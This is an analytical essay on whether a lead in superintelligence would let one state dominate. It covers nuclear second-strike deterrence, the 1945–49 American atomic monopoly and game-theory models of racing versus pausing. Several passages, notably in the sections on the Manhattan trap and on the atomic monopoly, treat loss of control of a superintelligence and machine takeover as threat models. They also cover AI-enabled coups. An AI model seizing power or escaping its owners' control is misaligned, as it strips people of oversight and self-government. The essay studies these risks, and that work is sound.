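AI companies have so far copied each other quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, about four months later. According to Forethought, DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1 made copying easier because it included a graph of how the model's performance rose with the computing power it used to answer.

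Amadori and colleagues quote an investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. In October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still competing at the frontier, so none had yet built a lead the others couldn't close, although all three could in principle still leave everyone else behind.

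Short leads are good evidence against the idea that whoever is ahead this month has already won. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the advantage a lead gives depends as much on the doubling time, *d*, as on the length of the lead, *L*. A four-month lead meant a factor of two or less in capability at the recent pace, but it would mean a factor of 16 if capability doubled monthly. Comparing released models can also be misleading, because a company may have a better one it hasn't released.

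The lead could lengthen if machines did the research. In a LessWrong reply to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argues that leaks and spying would then decline sharply, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader suggests that even a small nation with a large enough head start could then outgrow the world, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. Bostrom made a similar point in 2014, writing that an AI project would have no disgruntled employees to bribe.

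That would end only some kinds of theft. People would still own the computers, guard the buildings and use the products, and a rival could learn a good deal by buying a robot and taking it apart. Bostrom added that copying becomes harder for a follower who has fallen too far behind. A laggard might obtain the plans for a new chip but have no factory that could make it.

### Disarming a nuclear-armed rival

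A country with a large lead in technology and wealth would still have to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't dictate to Russia on matters that Russia considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes this comparison in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. He says that between nuclear powers, how much each side cares and how much risk it will take often matter more than which side is stronger.

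*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others through cyberattacks, drones and similar weapons, but its nuclear-armed rivals could still retaliate if it threatened their survival. Only a "strategic monopoly", in which rivals could no longer retaliate, would let one state rule everyone.

To rule over everyone else, the leader would have to remove its rivals' *second strike*, their ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of their own. Lalwani, a former White House technology official, lists three ways to do this: destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build defences that stop the missiles.

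The first is hardest at sea. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes, and underwater drones could add more. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

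Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which can hide under bridges or in tunnels. An attacker would have to find these at the same time as the submarines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 submarines and 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only about a one-in-three chance of destroying all 110. To have a 90% chance, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic.

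The chances of finding each submarine might not be independent. One breakthrough could reveal every submarine at once, which would greatly improve the attacker's odds, but one undetected flaw could also make the attacker miss them all. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's weapons with complete certainty. The president could hardly test the claim without starting a war.

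A difficulty with the second method is that states have planned for it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that fast autonomous weapons might knock out an enemy's command systems before it could respond. But each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government no longer exists.

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike, because it would have to stop only the weapons that survived. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies, in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that a frightened state could get around missile defences by smuggling bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. It wouldn't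 need AGI to do so, and a few bombs would make an invasion too dangerous to attempt.

Fearon concludes that even a state with AGI would find it extremely hard to escape mutual vulnerability. Winter-Levy and Lalwani broadly agree but hedge more. Their argument relies on rivals having time to respond to each advance, and Lalwani says a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

Other writers think this exception matters more than the rule. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could undo the protection that the threat of retaliation has given nuclear powers since the late 1950s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would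 have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, progress was slow enough for the Soviet Union to protect itself, but a superintelligence doing military research might jump decades ahead.

Deterrence would probably survive AI that improves over years, but nobody knows whether it would survive AI that improves over weeks. Even in the fast case, an attacker would have to put sensors in the water and interceptors on the ground, and a rival that saw them arriving could respond with measures as crude as more trucks and more decoys. Cyberattacks are the main worry because they need little construction. A state could lose control of its own missiles and find out only when it tried to launch them.

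Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could do harm, because it might make a state quicker to fire in a crisis. A lead in AI could therefore start a war even if it were too small for domination.

### Would the winner take over?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might choose not to dominate the world. Most states would not risk all their territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times as large. Leaders may also follow moral rules, or see that past revolutionaries seldom delivered what they had promised.

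Conspirators have to worry about each other too. If 60 people out of 100 seize power, 35 of the 60 could later push out the other 25, and then 20 of the 35 could do the same. This risk gives each member a reason to keep the existing rules, and Forethought's trading alliance would face the same problem.

Bostrom thinks superintelligence would weaken many of these restraints. It could make conquest easier, perhaps even allowing one nation to disarm all the others without killing anyone, and the moral objection to a war of conquest would then be much weaker. It could also help its owner predict what would happen next. If the machine itself held the advantage, it might have no aversion to risk, no moral rules against seizing power, and no fellow conspirators.

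He therefore expects that a future power with a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than past powers were. His claim is about temptation, so a government could still decline. But if rivals were a few months behind, that government would have to trust each of them to decline too.

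## What does the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 show?

From 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, only the United States had atomic weapons. It didn't use them to rule the world, and negotiations to put them under a world authority failed. This period is the nearest thing to a historical test of what a lead in superintelligence would do, but the test is imperfect because the United States had very few bombs for most of that time.

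### How much could the bombs do?

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for every year.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total explosive power in megatons (Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
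| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

There were no long-range missiles, so every bomb had to travel by aeroplane.

Hardly anyone in Washington knew these numbers. In January 1946, military planners wrote a war plan that assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

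In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on a plan to bomb 70 Soviet urban areas with atomic weapons in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause 4 million other casualties. It would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

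They did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to critically weaken its leaders' hold on the people. They thought most Soviet people would resent the United States and become more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, but would weaken as their supplies ran out.

The estimate also assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The officers still wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. But the United States would also have needed a large army to defeat and occupy the Soviet Union, and it had sent most of its soldiers home.

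### Proposals for a world authority

Within three days of the attack on Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing about how to control the bomb. In *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), he proposed an international authority that would own all uranium and all atomic bombs, with armed forces to protect them. He thought such an authority would be irresistible and would end war. But he feared the idea was utopian, because America and Russia would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. He described an alternative in which America would use its "temporary superiority" to make other countries disarm or join it in a close military alliance.

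The American, British and Canadian governments began by seeking an international agreement. In a joint statement in November 1945, they said that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and no nation could keep a monopoly of them (Hansard, 1945). Many scientists campaigned for international control, and a group of them published a book of essays in 1946 titled *One World or None*. Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, warned that once another country could make bombs in quantity, the United States would lose greatly without an agreement because its industries and people were so concentrated.

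The most detailed American proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, drafted by a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous atomic work itself. Countries could still run power stations under licence.

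The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if it collapsed, no single country would be left with all of them. This would make joining less risky, but it would also let governments seize the plants on their own territory. The report also relied on the hope that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel to make it very hard to use in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe say this hope has not been borne out.

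The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch proposed swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. The permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, would have no veto over such punishment. His plan began with a survey of Soviet atomic resources, while the United States went on making bombs.

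The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would remain.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Gromyko restated his objections the following March. The Archbishop of York told the Lords that Gromyko accepted inspection, but not of industries unconnected with atomic energy (Hansard, 1947). The archbishop thought this the most serious difficulty, since a country could make bombs in factories it claimed were making something else.

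The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than limited measures like the agency.

### Why did the negotiations fail?

Each plan required the other side to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans could learn what uranium and plants the Soviet Union had, and then withdraw with their own bombs intact. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only its scientific progress and its uranium to bargain with, and would have to reveal both under the plan. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could be confident that nobody else was making any.

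American planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty finding targets there. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have found the places it would want to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied one side without seeming to threaten the other's existence.

They call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and think better policymaking would probably not have saved it. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb and did not appear to fear an arms race. Many American officials believed that the bomb gave them bargaining power and that they would stay ahead for years. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

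Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who thinks Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They suggest Baruch had other motives, including vanity and a wish to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, but agree that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control.

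If Maddock is right, the Soviet refusal reveals little about how Stalin would have answered a sincere offer. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, but added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The first remark suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which Stalin would have gone ahead whatever Truman did. The second suggests it could have been a trust dilemma, in which Stalin might have accepted joint restraint if he had believed it was possible. Stalin's early commitment to building a bomb and his lack of fear of an arms race make the prisoner's dilemma more likely.

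### Could the United States have forced an agreement?

Russell came to favour the ultimatum. In an October 1945 article, he proposed that America and its allies form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. He wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused after having time to consider, a reason for war "would not be difficult to find".

Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's plan. Perkins (1994) treats it as conditional advocacy of preventive war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls it a conditional threat and argues that Russell meant to prevent a war. On either reading, the plan depended on the Soviet Union giving in or the United States being able to win a war if it didn't.

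Russell assumed that any wars needed to enforce disarmament would be brief and end in decisive American victory. Harmon and colleagues did not expect atomic bombing alone to bring surrender even in 1949, when the United States had many more bombs than in 1945. The Soviet Union had also recently lost more than 20 million people in a war with Germany without surrendering. An ultimatum in 1946 might have worked as a bluff, but the diplomat George Kennan warned that public threats could make it too damaging for the Soviet government to yield.

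Some Americans wanted to go further. Generals including Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the government did not do this:

- The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home.
- The Air Force had few bombs and did not know where to drop them.
- Soviet armies would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.
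- Officials thought they had plenty of time, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would most probably last until 1956.

American restraint had both moral and practical causes. Truman never had to choose between ruling the world and leaving it alone, because he could not have conquered the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses. The case is good evidence that a country can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, but it is much weaker evidence about what a government would do if it had such an advantage.

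### How would superintelligence differ?

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the result, so they recommend learning from how decisions were made rather than relying mainly on the outcome. Some of the reasons the monopoly achieved so little would also apply to superintelligence, but others might not.

On the official count, the American stockpile started at two bombs and grew 85-fold in four years, doubling about every seven and a half months. By the time the arsenal was large, the monopoly was over. In an intelligence explosion, each AI system would help build the next, which a bomb can't do, so the lead could become useful sooner.

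The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI would level off. Both differences strengthen the argument that the first owner could dominate, though AI's value may have a limit that nobody has noticed yet.

The bomb was a closely guarded secret, but researchers in many countries share much of what they know about AI, which makes a long lead less likely. A company could still keep a superintelligence to itself for a while, and rivals would have no warning, because a program running in a data centre is harder to detect than a nuclear test or a missile site.

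Secrecy also made American officials overestimate their arsenal and how long their monopoly would last. The owner of a superintelligence could make the same mistake and let a real advantage expire, or it could attack because it wrongly thought its rivals were about to catch up.

**Ease of copying.** The Soviet Union needed uranium, huge industrial plants and four years to match the American bomb, even with help from spies and an official American account of the project. DeepSeek took about four months to release a model similar to OpenAI's o1. A thief might also copy an entire AI system, whereas someone who stole plans for a bomb still had to build it. This difference most weakens the superintelligence argument, because the holder of an AI monopoly might have only months to gain a decisive advantage.

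People had to assemble each atomic bomb, fly it to its target and drop it, and any of them could refuse. A superintelligence could act for itself, so its owner would need fewer willing helpers. That would make a single world authority under human control easier to create, but it also raises the possibility of machine control. The atomic monopoly provides no evidence about that danger, because a bomb cannot take over from its owner. An owner who understood the danger might hesitate to use a superintelligence for a reason that Truman never had to consider.

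A country can threaten a city with an atomic bomb, but it can't use the bomb to collect taxes or police the streets. The bomb was disappointing even as a threat. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, turned to cooperation in late 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviet Union. A superintelligence might do the work of officials, detectives and police commanders, as Dubarle's machine for governing was supposed to do. A small group could then control a conquered country without a huge occupying army, which the United States did not have during its atomic monopoly.

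The prospect of machines running a foreign country's ministries strengthens the case for a lasting single world authority more than the case for a successful conquest, because a country that still has its own army can refuse to let them in. Some rivals of the country leading the race would also have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked until 1949, so the leading country would need a much larger advantage than the atomic monopoly gave the United States.

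## Is racing to superintelligence in a state's own interest?

Racing makes sense for a state that expects its rival to race whatever happens, or that fears defeat nearly as much as catastrophe. A state that fears catastrophe much more, and can trust its rival to hold back, does better by holding back too. The best-known advocates of racing and many of their critics agree that superintelligence would give its owner far more power than the atomic monopoly gave the United States, but they disagree about what rivals would do before it is built and what victory would be worth.

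### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for racing in Situational Awareness (2024). His example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

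Aschenbrenner doesn't think the United States can opt out of the contest. China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it could power larger data centres, and it could steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. If China's government won, an obedient robot army and police force could protect its rulers from coups and revolts indefinitely. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know which values are right, but he wants free countries to win because they can experiment and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship might never do.

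He also presents racing as the careful choice. A country with a two-month lead would have no time for caution, he argues, but one with a two-year lead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. The 2013 race model supports him on this point, since a leader in that model can take more precautions the further ahead it is.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be too easy to break. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators cut their arsenals but left each side with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If everyone had disarmed completely, a country that cheated could have threatened the rest with a few bombs. He compares a superintelligence treaty to complete disarmament because a secret lead of a few months might be decisive.

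He would therefore negotiate only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and on who may build such systems.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, though he has since called for the industry to slow down. He wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991". AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, takes this to mean a permanent version of the years after the Soviet collapse, when America had no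 equal.

The idea reached Congress the following month. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) listed a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI first among its 32 recommendations, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. AGI falls short of superintelligence, so a member of Congress could support the programme for its economic benefits without believing that anyone would dominate the world.

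### A promise from the winner

Aschenbrenner's deal would reach China when China had the most reason to attack. He knows this, and he intends the offer partly to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it without punishment.

The United States could make the promise more believable by giving China something that couldn't be taken back, such as a working copy of the system, but that would give up the American lead. If the United States offered the deal earlier, while China could still retaliate, China would have less reason to fear betrayal but also less reason to accept American terms.

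Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner's assumption that the United States would use a lead to make superintelligence safer. A lead improves safety only if the leader chooses to use it that way. They observe that the Trump administration has announced its intention to pursue "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

### The Manhattan trap

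Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would be very powerful, which most objections to racing start by doubting. They identify three barriers to a state winning the race and benefiting from it.

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence. Starting a full nuclear war to stop it would be suicidal, but they might expect to survive a limited conflict. They could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear weapon against data centres and chip factories. They would have to strike before the system was finished, because afterwards they could no longer resist.

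Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do. In that case they aren't racing towards it either, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- The United States hides how far it has got. This would be difficult, since rivals can watch power use, construction, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers.
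- Its rivals think they may win. In that case the race is close, and the comfortable lead that was supposed to pay for safety doesn't exist.

Spying presents a similar problem. If rivals can steal the work, they keep up. If they can't, they have more reason to attack.

**Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's army. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is also more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, because such an advantage requires capability to rise very quickly. Existing methods of control might stop working, and engineers would have little time to invent new ones.

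They first say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but later conclude that the probability is high. Their argument supports only the claim that losing control is more likely if progress is sudden than if it is gradual. It could still be unlikely in both cases if superintelligence turned out to be easy to control.

Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. AI Frontiers raises the question of how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled a superintelligence, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it. A race also favours secrecy, so the public might not learn about the new distribution of power until it was in place.

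Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma because even a state that raced alone would risk an attack, a machine it couldn't control and a coup. If those risks are large enough, the state would prefer joint restraint to an unopposed race.

### When restraint loses anyway

Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a cautious government would still build superintelligence. In their example, the United States is about to build one and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead. It considers Chinese domination and loss of control equally bad, so it goes ahead.

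Even an imperfect agreement could reverse this decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. The calculation also leaves out two of the three barriers. Suppose that building the system carries a 5% chance of provoking a war and a 10% chance of destroying American democracy, as well as the 10% chance of losing control. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 23%. The United States would then do better to stop, even without an agreement, if it thought all these outcomes equally bad.

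In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly argues that Amodei's coalition, often called the "entente" strategy, is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics.

### Would a rival really attack?

Katzke and Futerman treat awareness as something a rival either has or lacks. But a government needs to be much more confident to start a war than to fund a research programme.

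Suppose a government counts foreign domination as a loss of 100 and a war as a loss of 60, and believes that an attack would certainly stop the rival project. It gains by attacking only if it thinks the project is more than 60% likely to lead to domination. If running its own programme counts as a loss of 2 and would halve the chance of domination, the programme is worthwhile when that chance starts above 4%. A government that puts the chance between 4% and 60% would therefore race without attacking.

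Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival. A cyberattack might not do enough damage. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

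The danger of an attack may be small for most of a race and then rise sharply in the last months. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's case against starting a race, because a state could expect years of peaceful competition. It also makes Aschenbrenner's plan riskier, because the plan depends on calm negotiation during those months.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is modest evidence, because players in such a game already know that the technology matters, while real governments would have to infer this from incomplete intelligence.

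### What if the leader wants to win?

A state's leaders decide whether it races, and they may value victory differently from everyone else. Citizens would count a coup among the dangers of racing, but the person who carried it out might benefit from it.

In an invented example, a race ends in disaster 30% of the time, whoever wins. A side that races alone always wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. Defeat and disaster are both worth 0, and joint restraint is worth 10. Citizens value a safe victory at 12 if they keep their democracy and 2 if they lose it. They think these outcomes are equally likely, so a safe victory is worth 7 to them on average. Their leader expects to be in charge either way and values a safe victory at 20.

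| | Value to citizens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone** | 4.9 | 14 |
| **Joint restraint** | 10 | 10 |
| **Joint race** | 2.5 | 7 |
| **Restraining alone** | 0 | 0 |

The citizens are in a trust dilemma, so better information about the rival would reassure them. It would make no difference to their leader, who is in a prisoner's dilemma and would want to race even if certain that the rival had stopped.

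This is a serious objection to Katzke and Futerman, who model states as single actors that care mainly about their own survival. They have a reason to, since advocates say America must race to protect itself, but a politician who wants an "eternal 1991" wants more than protection.

The objection weakens as the danger grows, because leaders would suffer in a disaster too. If the invented race ended in disaster 60% of the time, racing alone would be worth only 8 to the leader, who would then prefer joint restraint. The leader's preference changes at a risk of 50%. Perhaps no argument about trust would persuade an ambitious leader who believes the risk is 10%, but courts or voters can still stop the project.

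Leaders also differ in how much they have to lose. A president who expects to lose the next election risks less by gambling than a secure dictator, who already has most of what victory would bring at home. Roussel and colleagues accept that their model leaves this out, and mention that an American party fighting to keep the presidency every four years may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

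### Losing the race, or stumbling into war

Rendall and colleagues focus on three dangers, which differ slightly from Katzke and Futerman's: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the machine. Advocates of racing often compare an American victory with a Chinese one, which makes the danger of being overtaken easy to forget. The United States can choose to enter a race, but it cannot choose the outcome, and at most one side can win.

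In *The Manhattan Trap*, a rival attacks after correctly working out what superintelligence would mean. Rendall and colleagues are just as worried about war through misjudgment. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles, and tests of it are often inaccurate. A secret cyberattack might also leave one side weaker than it knew. Two governments could therefore enter a crisis each believing that it would probably win.

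Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and people already fear that China and the United States could go to war over its disputed status. A race to superintelligence would give both countries another reason to fight over Taiwan.

On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose five governments each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 41%. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those projects could have paid for today's largest systems, though, so the number of actors who matter may be much smaller than 72.

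They also recommend that states share what they learn about making superintelligence safe, which a state could do without a treaty. Each government has reason to share this with its rivals, because none benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

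The comparison is limited because a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions may also make it more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the explosion any bigger. If misbehaving systems were holding back a Chinese laboratory, American safety research might help it go faster. A government that took Rendall and colleagues' advice would probably want to share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour before methods for making systems more reliable at their tasks.

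They don't think China is visibly racing to superintelligence yet, and they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They think a state that prepares for a rival to race may cause the rival to do so.

### When does a pause pay?

Roussel and colleagues calculated how bad a catastrophe must be for a moratorium to be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

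In this model, a state that pauses can still win, but more slowly. If both states race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty in the contest. Racing against a state that has paused multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, that is about 4.5, so a state level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

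Suppose two evenly matched states have *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −4. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.50. The same method gives the rest of the table.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
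|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always better |

The formulas put the boundaries at catastrophe severities of about 1.6 and 8.9. These correspond to how a leader would choose between certain defeat and a gamble that ends in either victory or catastrophe. A leader who would accept more than a 39% chance of catastrophe rates its severity below 1.6 and will race. One whose limit is between 10% and 39% is in a trust dilemma. One who would refuse anything above 10% will pause whatever the rival does.

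Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In this example, such officials would face one of the two dilemmas. At a risk of 15% or 20%, they could still stop racing if they trusted the other side.

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations four strategic worlds:

- *Preemption*: both states race. It includes the prisoner's dilemma.
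- *Trust*: the two states are in a trust dilemma.
- *Safe Harmony*: both pause.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses, requires a gap between the two states. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. When the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best by pausing, since it will probably win anyway, while the laggard does best by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Below that range both race, and above it both pause. With this lead, a stable pause becomes possible when the harm reaches 3.6, whereas evenly matched states can't be sure of one until it reaches 8.9.

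Lower stakes also help. With evenly matched states and *W* at 0.7, the boundaries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty lowers the upper boundary even further. With σ at 0.2 and *W* back at 1, the boundaries are about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances. Here σ measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas.

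### What the pause has to achieve

The model optimistically assumes that a pause removes all danger from the machine, but the conclusion doesn't depend very heavily on this. If a pause left a 5% risk of catastrophe and slowed a state down correspondingly less, the lower boundary in the example would rise only from about 1.6 to 2.0.

More importantly, the pause leads to a winner. When *W* is 1, two states that pause each accept a 50% chance of total defeat. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, by contrast, if both states hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and both stay secure.

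Whether restraint lasts can determine which dilemma a government faces. Suppose a government considers defeat and catastrophe equally bad, as Katzke and Futerman's does. In the evenly matched example, racing alone is worth about 0.69 to it and pausing together is worth 0.50, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. But if both sides' restraint lasted and the government cared only about survival, restraint would be worth the full 1, and it would be in a trust dilemma instead. A promise of permanent restraint, if each side believed it, could therefore stop a race that a promise to wait five years might not.

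Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They point to a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and to polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite government action in 2023 and 2024, such as Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Public opinion is an imperfect guide to *C*, which in the model has to be the value that the decision-maker assigns. Anyone can check the model's algebra, but two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which published both the statement and the polling.

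### Who would control the winner?

A government can win the race, keep control of the machine and still leave its own citizens worse off. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least stand aside, but AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials.

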